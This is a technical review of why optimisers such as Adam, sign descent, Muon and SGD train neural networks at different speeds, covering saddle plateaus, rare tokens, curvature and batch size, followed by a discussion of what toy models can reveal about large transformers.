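For m = 1, growth is exponential and the plateau lengthens with the logarithm of one over the initial size. For m above 1, the plateau lengthens as a power of one over the initial size, and for m below 1, its length hardly depends on the initial size. Sign descent has m below 1 for every L. Gradient flow has m = 1 for two weights and m = 4/3 for three, as in linear attention with separate key and query weights. In the three-weight case, with an input variance of 1, gradient flow takes 98 units of time to grow each weight from 0.01 to 0.5. Sign descent takes 0.49, the same as with two weights.

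Jacobs and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how fast the loss converges. If one weight starts at zero and the others at λ, the bound is proportional to λ^(q(L−1)). For two weights and λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.0001 under gradient flow and 0.01 under sign descent. These are worst-case figures, and gradient flow in the two-weight model leaves the saddle after a time of order ln(1/λ), much sooner than the 1/λ² implied by the bound. For products of three or more weights, the bound applies to sign descent but not to gradient flow.

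They tested the idea by fine-tuning pretrained networks, which means training them further on a new task. These included ResNet-18, an image network, and BERT, a transformer pretrained on text. BERT's new task was to classify whether two sentences have the same meaning.

| Optimiser and learning rate | BERT, accuracy on sentence pairs | ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, small | 43.9% | 19.2% |
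| SGD, larger and tuned | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| Adam, small | 86.0% | 95.2% |

Tuning the learning rate closes most of the accuracy gap between SGD and Adam. With a small learning rate, SGD also moves the weights much less than Adam does, so poor accuracy alone does not show that SGD was stuck at a saddle. The curvature of the loss is more direct evidence. After ResNet-18 was fine-tuned with Adam, the loss curved downwards in fewer directions, and less sharply, than after fine-tuning with SGD. This supports the predicted difference between the optimisers, but in a pretrained network rather than one starting from small random weights.

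### Muon and the order of learning

Muon works with whole weight matrices, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are called singular values. Muon rescales each update to bring all its nonzero singular values close to 1. In the 2 × 2 example, it would learn the weak pattern by time 0.1 and the strong one by time 1, with or without the rotation.

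*To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses a simplified Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network, this version learns a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to √s, so weaker patterns again finish first. In linear attention, however, the directions with the largest variance finish first, as they do under gradient flow. For very long prompts, learning a direction with input variance λ requires the product of three weights to reach 1/λ. Simplified Muon makes all three weights grow at the same constant speed, so the product reaches 1/λ in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3).

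The table applies this to the four variances from the staircase simulation of Zhang and colleagues. The gradient flow column uses the plateau formula 1/(λ²ε), where ε is now the initial size of the weights, set to 0.01.

| Variance λ | Gradient flow | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | 1,111 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.15 |

The last direction takes 16 times as long to learn as the first under gradient flow, but only 1.6 times as long under simplified Muon. All heads grow from the start under simplified Muon, so the staircase in the loss disappears, although they still finish in the same order. The proof assumes that there are as many heads as input directions and that each head already points along its own direction.

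The researchers also used the full version of Muon to train a small transformer with two softmax attention layers, which received numbers from 1 to 8 as discrete tokens. Each sequence moved around the circle of numbers by a fixed skip, so one with skip 3 might begin 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training data contained the skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. With SGD, the model handled −2 almost as well as 2, but with Muon it did poorly on −2. The SGD model relied mainly on one head, while the Muon model used both heads more equally. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison covers only what the two models had learned by the end of training, not when each head grew.

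Another experiment changed the strength of a pattern in the data. The researchers trained an image network to recognise handwritten digits, adding to each training image a pixel whose position revealed the digit. They then tested the network on images without this pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. The researchers' explanation is that SGD concentrates first on the stronger feature, which is the digit if the pixel is faint and the pixel if it is bright, while Muon learns both together. The effect of changing the pattern's strength thus carried over from linear networks to a nonlinear one.

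### The one-third law under Adam

The one-third law of Liu and colleagues describes slow progress late in training, when a softmax has to learn nearly certain choices, rather than an early plateau. Under gradient flow, the loss falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is training time, so halving the loss takes eight times as much training. The law depends on the loss being proportional to 1/β, where β is the typical size of the scores. Liu and colleagues prove this proportionality for a wide range of loss functions. Under sign descent, β would grow at a constant rate and the loss would fall as 1/τ, so halving it would take only twice as much training.

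Liu and colleagues repeated their toy experiments with Adam. The toy model receives Gaussian vectors and has two softmaxes, one that weights eight matrices and another that weights 128 possible outputs. It learns to imitate a fixed model of the same design. The researchers varied how sharp the choices had to be across 192 runs with SGD and another 192 with Adam. With both optimisers, the loss fell approximately as τ^(−1/3) whenever at least one softmax had to learn sharp choices. The curves for different learning rates overlapped less closely under Adam than under SGD. When neither softmax needed sharp choices, Adam became unstable late in training.

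A version with real attention over eight tokens also followed the law under AdamW, although its attention weights were aligned with those of the fixed model from the start. Liu and colleagues compared the curves from the Adam runs with a line of slope −1/3 instead of fitting an exponent.

Noise could explain why Adam behaves more like gradient flow than like sign descent here. Late in training, only inputs with nearly tied scores produce a sizeable gradient, and their share of the data is proportional to 1/β. Adam divides by the typical size of the noisy gradient, which is then proportional to 1/√β. The average gradient that increases β is proportional to 1/β², so β grows at a rate proportional to β^(−3/2). By this rough estimate, β would grow as τ^(2/5) and the loss would fall as τ^(−2/5). An exponent of 2/5 is hard to distinguish from 1/3 by comparing loss curves with a line.

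Liu and colleagues also trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to reproduce the final scores of an already trained copy, which bypasses the softmax that turns those scores into probabilities. The output layer's scores levelled off, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3), and the later part of the loss curve followed the law. A language model's late progress can therefore be slow even without an output softmax.

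### Trapping near merged neurons

Sign descent leaves saddles quickly, but gradient noise can hold training near them. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical. The network then behaves as if it had one fewer neuron. Such a state can be a saddle point, where the loss would fall if the two neurons' weights became different.

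Noise can draw similar neurons together because the difference between their gradients shrinks as they approach each other. Suppose each training step multiplies the distance between them by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so the distance almost certainly shrinks in the long run, even though the average factor is 1.05.

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, extend this kind of trapping from SGD to Adam and AdamW. Adam rescales each weight separately, so their argument can use only symmetries that swap weights, but swapping two neurons is one of these. Let Y be the squared distance of the two neurons from the merged state. The theorem requires an inequality to hold throughout a ring around this state. Roughly, the inward pull of the gradient, of weight decay and of the shrinking effect in the example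 must outweigh the outward push of noise and the approximation errors. If the neurons start at Y₀, the probability that they reach an outer limit R before an inner core is at most

(Y₀/R)^α + 2δ.

α is a number between 0 and 1 for which the inequality holds, and δ is the probability that Adam's running averages stray too far from the quantities they estimate. With α = 0.5 and Y₀ = R/100, the bound is 10% plus 2δ. The proof also assumes that gradients are clipped and that the running average v stays nearly constant while the neurons are in the ring.

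Ramachandran and Sra tested the theorem's inequality on pairs of MLP neurons in a transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. The inequality held at 50% to 62% of checkpoints, or 62% to 66% when they counted only pairs already close to merging. The neurons moved towards each other on average at 63% to 74% of checkpoints. Because the theorem needs the inequality to hold throughout the ring, these figures support temporary attraction rather than a lasting trap. Sudden instabilities also restarted the merging process about once every 1.4/(1 − β₂) steps, which would be 1,400 steps for β₂ = 0.999. The theorem's guarantee covers less than one of these intervals.

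The model's accuracy on unseen problems stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Before this rise, the variation between training runs peaked at epochs 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000. Ramachandran and Sra interpret these peaks as groups of neurons merging one after another. They do not claim that merging alone caused the rise. They leave measurements in large-scale training to future work, so the condition remains untested for language models.

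### Training paths under AdamW and SGD

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) compares the paths that different optimisers take through weight space. The model, a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers and 51 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, with about one sequence in ten replaced by a memory test. Xu measured how many directions are needed to describe how the weights moved between steps 600 and 2,000.

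| Optimiser | Loss after 4,000 steps | Share of movement in main direction | Directions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.59 | 61.5% | 9 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.10 | 100% | 1 |
| SGD without momentum | 8.12 | 100% | 1 |

The main direction of movement is even more dominant under SGD than under AdamW, and SGD lacks only the movement in other directions. This contradicts Xu, who calls AdamW's main direction a backbone and concludes that SGD eliminates this structure.

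The comparison is also uneven because AdamW had learned far more by then. To control for progress, Xu compared the paths at a loss of about 5.2, where SGD with momentum levels off. AdamW passes this loss before step 200, the first checkpoint after the start, so Xu had to use groups of three or four early checkpoints around it. The main direction accounted for 69% to 82% of the movement under AdamW and 98% under SGD. This only partly removes the confound, because AdamW's loss was still falling quickly during these checkpoints while SGD's weights barely moved. The comparison also used only one random seed.

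Weight decay is probably a more serious confound. It shrinks all weights proportionally, moving them in a straight line towards zero. At the full learning rate, it removed about 0.5% of each weight per step under SGD with momentum, ten times as much as under AdamW. With the standard GPT-2 initialisation and Xu's learning-rate schedule, weight decay alone would move the weights by about 40 units without momentum and 55 with it, close to the 40.2 and 54.2 that Xu measured. The single direction under SGD is therefore probably just the weights shrinking. Weight decay alone would also have shrunk the momentum run's weights to less than 1% of their initial size by step 2,000, which could explain why its loss levelled off. A fairer comparison would train with SGD without weight decay and save checkpoints often enough to compare runs at the same loss.

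Xu also varied β₂ in AdamW. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced the share of the main direction from 68.8% to 63.8%. With β₂ = 0, the share fell to 52.5% and the weights moved more than a thousand times as far. Adam still normalises at β₂ = 0, although Xu describes this setting as training without normalisation. It divides by the size of the current gradient alone, so the step becomes very large whenever that gradient is close to zero and the momentum is not. The gradual change between 0.99 and 0.80 is better evidence that the averaging in v shapes the path.

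## Why Adam beats SGD on language

Adam usually trains transformers on text much faster than SGD does, although the two often perform about equally well on image networks. To find out why, researchers have looked for the simplest models that show the same gap. Most proposed explanations concern rare tokens, curvature or gradient noise, but it may also contribute that sign descent, which Adam resembles, escapes saddle points quickly.

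### A gap without tokens

In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) found that Adam lowered the training loss faster than SGD even in a small model trained without text, with tuned learning rates and momentum for both optimisers. The model had three layers of linear attention, with merged key and query matrices and no MLPs. They trained it on in-context regression with 5 input dimensions and 20 examples per prompt.

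The linear attention model reproduced other measurements from full transformers. Its gradient noise was heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a Gaussian distribution, and the curvature along each update was lower for Adam than for SGD. Ahn and colleagues also compared condition numbers, here the largest curvature of the loss divided by the median. In three layers of a full transformer, this number was 1.4 to 3.5 times as large along SGD's path as along Adam's, and in the linear attention model it was 1.6 to 9.6 times as large.

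Ahn and colleagues then found that adding layers widened the gap between Adam and SGD. Heavier-tailed inputs made the gradient noise heavier-tailed and slowed both optimisers, but did not noticeably change Adam's relative advantage. This counts against heavy-tailed noise as the main cause of the gap, as does earlier work by Kunstner and others (2023), who found a gap even when every step used the full dataset and so had no noise.

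The experiment shows that a gap between Adam and SGD can arise without tokens, but it doesn't show that the gap on text has the same cause. The inputs are continuous vectors and the output is a single number, so nothing in the task corresponds to a rare word. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that regression may not capture the relevant features of language, and they offer no theory of why the gap appears.

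### Rare tokens and a single step size

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trace much of the gap to rare tokens. In their simplest model, each token k has its own error w_k and its own loss ½w_k², and the total loss weights each token by its frequency π_k. Gradient descent with step size α then gives

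w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)ᵗ w_k(0).

Gradient descent with learning rate α = 1 halves the error on a token of frequency 0.1 in about 7 steps, and the error on a token of frequency 0.001 in about 693. Raising α to 10 removes the frequent token's error in a single step, but the rare token's error still takes 69 steps to halve. If α exceeds 20, the frequent token's error grows. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 reduces either error from 1 to 0.5 in 50 steps.

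Slow progress on rare words matters in language because, under Zipf's law, the many rare words together make up a large share of the text. By contrast, if one of two classes makes up 99% of the data, slow progress on the other can affect only 1% of the examples.

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on WikiText-103 and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all ten.

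They then created the same imbalance in images. To MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class, they added roughly 10,000 new classes with five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent and Adam both fitted the original digits, but on the enlarged dataset gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the images. Adam also outperformed SGD when they trained an image network on a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, in which the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k. On a balanced subset of similar size, the two performed about equally well.

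These experiments change the suspected cause directly, so they are stronger evidence than measurements of curvature along a training path. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD, as the explanation predicts. The gap persisted with full-batch training, so small batches missing rare tokens are not the only cause. However, gradient descent can fit every class quickly despite the imbalance if the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, because the model then learns each example independently.

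Kunstner and colleagues also explain why Adam's rescaling helps with rare tokens. In the output layer, each token has its own row of weights. Once the model gives the correct token a substantial probability p, the gradient for that token's row is roughly proportional to (1 − p)π_k and the curvature to p(1 − p)π_k, where π_k is the token's frequency. Rare tokens therefore have both small gradients and low curvature. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so it takes relatively larger steps for these tokens, and the low curvature makes those steps safe. The link between gradient size and curvature develops during training, since all rows start with the same curvature.

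For cross-entropy, they prove a result in a simpler case, where every class has its own one-hot input. Late in training, the loss ℓ_k of class k approximately follows

gradient flow: dℓ_k/dt ∝ −π_kℓ_k², sign descent: dℓ_k/dt ∝ −ℓ_k.

Under gradient flow, the loss on class k falls as 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the class's frequency and t is training time, so a class that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. The example favours sign descent because each input affects its own set of weights, whereas real token vectors affect overlapping sets.

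### How the gap grows with vocabulary

Kunstner and Bach worked out how the difference depends on the vocabulary size d in their squared-error bigram model. Under Zipf's law, and with a step size of one over the highest token frequency, gradient descent learns the token of rank k in roughly k/2 steps. The k most common tokens account for about ln k / ln d of the loss that training can remove. To leave only a fraction ε of this loss, gradient descent therefore has to learn about d^(1−ε) tokens, which takes

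t ≈ ½ d^(1−ε).

Sign descent does not have to wait for rare tokens, but each weight ends up jumping back and forth around its target. With many weights, these small errors add up, so the steps have to be small. With a suitable step size, the number of steps is approximately

t ≈ ½ √d · √((1/ε − 1)/1.64).

The table applies both formulas to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The figures are rough because the formulas describe the limit of very large vocabularies.

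| Share of removable loss remaining | Gradient descent, steps | Sign descent, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 | 70 |
| 10% | 5,700 | 210 |
| 1% | 14,400 | 690 |

Gradient descent and sign descent reach a rough solution at similar speeds, but sign descent reaches an accurate one far faster. Kunstner and Bach tested the theory with bigram statistics from OpenWebText. Both loss curves came close to the predictions, and once they had fitted one constant for each method, the number of steps grew with vocabulary size as predicted. The predicted rate therefore held for real token frequencies, although the model was still linear and trained without noise or momentum.

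The theory also predicts that gradient descent would have the advantage if token frequencies fell as 1/k² instead of 1/k. A larger vocabulary would then not slow gradient descent, but sign descent would still need about √d steps.

In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025, revised 2026) extended the comparison to the softmax. They started with a one-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and simplified it step by step. They first trained only the output layer, then removed attention, and finally gave every token the same embedding. The gap between sign descent and SGD remained after each simplification, and also when they used the full dataset instead of batches.

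The final model ignores context and learns only the token frequencies p_k. It has one score θ_k per token and minimises

Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k), with q = softmax(θ).

The gradient for θ_k is q_k − p_k. With 10,000 tokens and all scores starting at zero, every q_k is 0.0001, and the rarest token's true frequency p_k is about 0.00001. Its gradient is about 0.00009, but its score has to fall to about 1 below the average. With a step size of 1, that takes more than 10,000 steps.

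Yadav and colleagues prove that, for a small target error and a step size independent of the vocabulary size d, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to d. For sign descent, the error after T steps is at most of order (log d)²/T, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Increasing the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore makes gradient descent need nearly ten times as many steps, but raises sign descent's error bound after a given number of steps by only about 56%.

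The proof does not cover Adam, and Yadav and colleagues note that existing theory cannot explain Adam's advantage even in this tiny model. With noisy gradients, their bounds for sign descent contain extra terms that shrink as the batch grows, and the bounds guarantee an advantage only when the batch is large enough.

### Curvature in blocks

Other researchers look for the cause in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which works best if the curvature for one weight depends little on the others. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) found that Adam did worse than gradient descent on random quadratic losses with dense Hessians, in which most pairs of weights interact. Adam's rescaling became more effective as the Hessian got closer to diagonal.

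Zhang found that the Hessian of a neural network becomes nearly block-diagonal during training. The large entries mostly connect weights that feed the same neuron or, for queries and keys, weights in the same attention head. Matrix multiplication helps explain this, since each output of y = Wx depends on only one row of W. In transformers, the blocks also differ greatly in curvature, so a learning rate that suits one block can be too large or too small for another. Zhang argues that the block structure and the differences in curvature together give Adam its advantage over SGD.

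The Hessian account overlaps with the one based on token frequencies. The output layer has one Hessian block per token, and once the model has learned a token, the curvature of its block is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. But blocks can also differ for reasons unrelated to the data, so under the Hessian account Adam could still beat SGD in models without rare tokens.

### SGD with small batches

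Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for language-model settings in which SGD works. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large text collection, using sequences of 512 tokens. They tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers for each batch size. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on unseen text. The last column and the number of steps are calculated from the figures in the paper.

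| Sequences per batch | Steps | Adam, perplexity | SGD, perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

With even smaller batches and longer training, SGD overtook Adam. This happened in a model with 410 million parameters after 500,000 steps with batches of 8 sequences, and in one with a billion parameters after 850,000 steps with batches of 16. Both Adam runs used β₂ = 0.95, so Adam estimated gradient sizes from only about 20 recent steps. Under Zhang's convergence theory, Adam needs a larger β₂ when batches are small, so raising it might have removed SGD's lead.

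Srećković and colleagues argue that none of the existing explanations accounts for SGD's success with small batches:

- **Rare tokens:** Token frequencies were similar in small and large batches. With 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD fell behind on all tokens, and most of all on rare ones. With 64, rare tokens caused no such extra difficulty.
- **Differences between Hessian blocks:** This explanation predicts the gap from the Hessian at the start of training, which is the same for every batch size. In simulated quadratic losses, uneven blocks widened the gap, but Adam benefited from larger batches even without them.
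- **Curvature along the update:** This curvature was low whenever training went well, with either optimiser, so it does not explain why SGD succeeds in one setting and fails in another.
- **Heavy-tailed noise:** Smaller batches are noisier, yet they reduced the gap.

These results rule out the claim that rare tokens always make SGD fail, but they are easier to reconcile with the mechanism Kunstner and colleagues propose. In their model, progress on a rare token depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The best learning rate for SGD was 0.5 with both 64 and 1,024 sequences per batch. The small-batch run took 16 times as many steps on the same amount of text, so by their model it should learn rare tokens better.

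The number of steps is not the whole explanation, because the gap also grew with batch size when the number of steps stayed fixed. Here noise offers a better explanation. Suppose a weight's gradient has mean g, and a single example adds Gaussian noise of size σ. With B examples per batch, the average sign of the measured gradient is

erf(√(B/2) · g/σ),

where erf is the error function, which is nearly linear for small values. If g/σ = 0.01, the average sign is about 0.06 for B = 64 and 0.25 for B = 1,024. Sign descent therefore moves about four times as far per step in the right direction with the larger batch. SGD's average step is proportional to g whatever the batch size, unless the learning rate changes too. Srećković and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Compagnoni and colleagues (2025) and apply it to Adam by analogy.

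They also tested whether SGD's problem with large batches comes from the length or the direction of its steps. Steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length did about as badly as SGD. Capping the largest 10% of entries in SGD's momentum narrowed the gap with Adam but did not close it. Kunstner and colleagues likewise found that normalising the length of the gradient helps less than changing its direction.

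### No single cause

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations on web text, images, human DNA and molecules. For each kind of data, they trained a transformer and a network of another type. They varied the batch size while keeping the number of training examples fixed, and tuned the learning rate and momentum each time. They compared training loss and used no weight decay in the main experiments.

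| Experiment | Batch size | Lower loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on web text | 1,024 | Adam | 8% |
| Same model with convolutions instead of attention | 1,024 | Adam | 10% |
| Transformer on DNA, with five tokens | 256 | Adam | 11% |
| Transformer predicting a property of molecules | 1,024 | Adam | 20% |
| Transformer on images with Zipf-like class frequencies | 256 | SGD | 12% |

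Adam's advantage therefore does not require softmax attention or a large vocabulary with many rare tokens. The DNA letters are almost equally common, and the molecule task has no classes. The image result shows that using a transformer on data with rare classes does not guarantee an advantage for Adam. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Kunstner and colleagues with a vision transformer on imbalanced images, and found that using a newer version of the model and limiting gradient size reduced the gap in loss between Adam and SGD from 0.183 to 0.012.

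Rare tokens may still matter for text. In another experiment, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained some layers of a language model with Adam and the rest with SGD, using a batch size of 1,024.

| Layers trained with Adam | Gap to training all layers with Adam |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| Normalisation | 7.6% |
| Embeddings | 5.7% |
| Output | 2.6% |
| Normalisation, embeddings and output | 1.0% |

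Using Adam for the output layer alone removed more than two thirds of the gap. We would expect this if token frequencies caused the gap, because each token has its own weights in that layer. But the experiment did not vary token frequencies, so we cannot tell their effect apart from the effects of other properties of the output layer.

The architecture also affects which optimiser does better on the same data. On ImageNet-21K, a larger photo collection, SGD reached a 13% lower loss than Adam with ResNet-50, an older image network. Replacing the network's batch normalisation with LayerNorm reduced SGD's lead to 7%. Then replacing the ReLU activation function with the smoother GELU put Adam ahead by 0.5%, and also changing the type of convolution increased Adam's lead to 12%.

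In most settings, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD to Adam. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the architecture, and was largest for images. Two exceptions were the transformer trained on DNA, which did better with Adam even with one sequence per batch, and ResNet-50, which did better with SGD even with 65,536 images per batch. The crossover also depends on tuning. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues kept β₁ and β₂ equal, but found that tuning them separately improved Adam at batch sizes near 1.

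The proposed explanation for the crossover comes from comparing theoretical error bounds for sign descent and for SGD with normalised steps. In a simple quadratic loss with d weights, the comparison depends on r, the sum of all curvatures divided by the largest one. If r is above d^(1/3), SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If r is below d^(1/3), sign descent has the better bound, either at every batch size or only beyond a crossover batch size. For d = 1,000, the threshold is 10. Equal curvatures give r = 1,000, which favours SGD, while making the k-th curvature proportional to 1/k gives r ≈ 7.5, which is below the threshold.

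This agrees with the idea that uneven curvature favours Adam, but the prediction now also depends on batch size. However, the theory allows all three observed patterns, and the researchers used each experiment's outcome to decide which case it belonged to. Measuring r in the networks before comparing the optimisers would be a stronger test.

A theory based on gradient flow cannot predict a crossover that depends on batch size. As SGD's learning rate approaches zero, its noise averages out and it follows gradient flow whatever the batch size. Researchers who compare such a theory's predictions with an Adam run should repeat the comparison at several batch sizes, since a match at one may disappear at another.

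SGD's success with small batches does not justify the gradient-flow assumption either, because the best SGD runs used high momentum and large learning rates, both of which gradient flow leaves out. Two optimisers can also reach the same loss after learning patterns in a different order, and neither group of researchers compared the order in which their models learned patterns such as induction.

The language model that used Adam for only some layers could be used to test this. Its attention layers and MLPs were trained with SGD, yet its loss came within 1% of the loss reached with Adam on every layer. If gradient-flow predictions about attention held in this model but failed when every layer used Adam, the cause would be the use of Adam on the attention layers and MLPs, since the data and architecture would be the same.

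## What a toy result can show about a larger model

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a result from a simplified model provides about a larger one. This is partly because they use simplified models for different purposes, and a model that helps identify a possible cause may be poor at predicting numerical values.

### What simplified models are good for

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that theorists should first study models whose layers multiply one another but have no nonlinear activation functions, until the limits of such models are clear. Their argument starts from a comparison. Suppose a model has to learn two features with the same target strength of 1, and σ² is the variance of a feature's input. Gradient flow with one weight per feature, or with a product of two, gives

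one weight: dθ/dt = −σ²(θ − 1),

two weights: da/dt = −σ²b(ab − 1), db/dt = −σ²a(ab − 1).

In this example, the two features have variances 1 and 0.5, θ starts at zero, and a and b start at 0.01. When the model with one weight per feature has learned 90% of the first feature, it has learned 68% of the second. When the model with two weights per feature has learned 90% of the first, it has learned only 3% of the second. Both models can represent the same functions and train on the same data, so the learning in stages must come from multiplying the two weights. Researchers cannot isolate a cause this cleanly in a full transformer.

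A solved model can also help researchers choose what to measure. In earlier work, Nam and colleagues studied a set of artificial skills, some needed far more often than others. They fitted a two-weight model to the growth of one skill, then used it to predict how the others would grow in a network with a nonlinear activation function. The predictions were close, although the simple model had the skills built in and only needed to learn their strengths.

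Simplified models can also show that a supposed cause is unnecessary. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Analyses of simpler models attribute this delay to the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. Grokking had seemed to depend on the peculiarities of artificial data because it first appeared on tasks such as modular arithmetic. In experiments cited by Nam and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2024) scaled down the network's output to avoid the lazy regime. The delay disappeared both for handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer on modular addition.

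A factor that is not necessary for an effect can still contribute to it. Rare tokens, for example, are not necessary for a gap between Adam and SGD, but they may still cause much of the gap on text.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives more practical reasons for using small artificial tasks. When researchers train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move its accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while many proposed improvements add about 2 points. Web text also contains so few examples of some skills that every model of this size fails to learn them. Allen-Zhu therefore trains small models on tasks that each require one skill, such as following a chain of links through a shuffled list without writing down the intermediate steps, and compares this to studying motion without friction.

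### When a false assumption does no harm

The standard formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, 2π√(length/g), assumes a tiny swing. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the true time is 0.2% longer, and at 90 degrees it is 18% longer. The formula explains why long pendulums are slow, but it can't explain why wide swings take longer, because the assumption removes the width from the equation.

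According to a common view in the philosophy of science, a false assumption does not undermine an explanation if it concerns something that makes no difference to the fact being explained. Whether gradient flow is a good assumption therefore depends on the fact being explained. Liu and colleagues derived their one-third law from gradient flow, and their toy model's loss fell at about the same rate under Adam. But the assumption can be decisive for plateaus near a saddle point. When Jacobs and colleagues replaced gradient flow with sign descent in their models of multiplied weights, that was enough to change how the models leave a saddle.

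Physicists can also calculate the pendulum formula's error, which for moderate swings is close to the square of the angle (in radians) divided by 16, so they know in advance when the formula will fail. Theorists rarely have such an estimate for the effect of leaving out MLPs or replacing tokens with random vectors. Nam and colleagues suggest treating nonlinearity as a small correction to a solved model, which might provide one. Without an estimate, theorists can drop a simplifying assumption and check whether the result changes, which philosophers call robustness analysis.

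### The same curve from different mechanisms

A matching loss curve is weak evidence for a mechanism. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) follows up the work on small tasks with 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens. Some were transformers and others were recurrent models, which compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory. One recurrent design, gated linear attention, adds each new item to the memory while older content fades. Another, Gated DeltaNet, looks up what the memory returns for the new item, then writes only a correction.

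Allen-Zhu also trained versions with Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of the vectors at the current and three previous positions. With these layers, the two recurrent designs had nearly identical loss curves. Even the small rises and falls matched, because both models saw the same batches in the same order. Allen-Zhu suggests that the correction rule may mainly help a model use neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. The curves alone don't prove this, because two different mechanisms can lower the loss equally. At 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet still scored a point higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

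Mechanisms that produce the same curve may respond differently to the same change. For example, smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau most in linear attention with separate keys and queries, much less in the two-weight model, and hardly at all in the sparse attention model. A researcher can therefore vary the size of the initial weights to distinguish between explanations that fit a single run equally well.

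Choosing what to plot can also create an apparent match. Chen and colleagues tracked six tokens on each real dataset, whereas Im and colleagues compared whole weight matrices with their predictions. The risk of an accidental match grows with the size of the model. Suppose each attention head has a 5% chance of resembling the predicted pattern by accident. In a model with 16 independent heads, there is a 56% chance that at least one does. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, so we would expect about 19 such heads.

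Researchers can't display every head and token of a large model, but they can fix the rule for selecting them before training and report how well randomly chosen heads match. The choice of checkpoint also needs care. Allen-Zhu found that MMLU scores rose and fell by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, while Canon layers improved the largest transformer by only 1.8 points. Comparing the full curves showed that the improvement lasted.

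### Solutions that training does not find

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. The recurrent models with 8 billion parameters can hold about a million numbers in each layer's memory, far more than they need to store five names and birth years. Allen-Zhu tested the models' recall by stating five people's birth years and then asking for one. With no other text, every model answered almost perfectly. When 2,000 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements, the best of these recurrent models was right 68% of the time, compared with more than 97% for the transformers.

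This objection is strongest against theories that only construct a solution. In principle, it does not apply to theories of plateaus and staircases, which analyse training itself, although their conclusions depend on the optimiser and the initial weights. A construction is still useful, because if a model fails at something its memory could hold, the cause must be how it learned to use that memory. Allen-Zhu leaves open whether much longer training or better data would solve the problem.

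### A synthetic test that was too easy

A simplification can also remove the difficulty that matters. Several architectures replace attention with gated convolutions, which combine tokens using learned weights that do not adapt to the text. These architectures perfectly solved the usual recall test, in which each prompt lists pairs of tokens and ends with a single query, much like the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues.

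On real text, however, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that gated convolutions predicted worse than attention. On average, 82% of the difference came from 6.4% of the tokens. These tokens complete a pair that has already appeared in the same text but was uncommon in training, such as the surname in a second mention of "Tim Rice". An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

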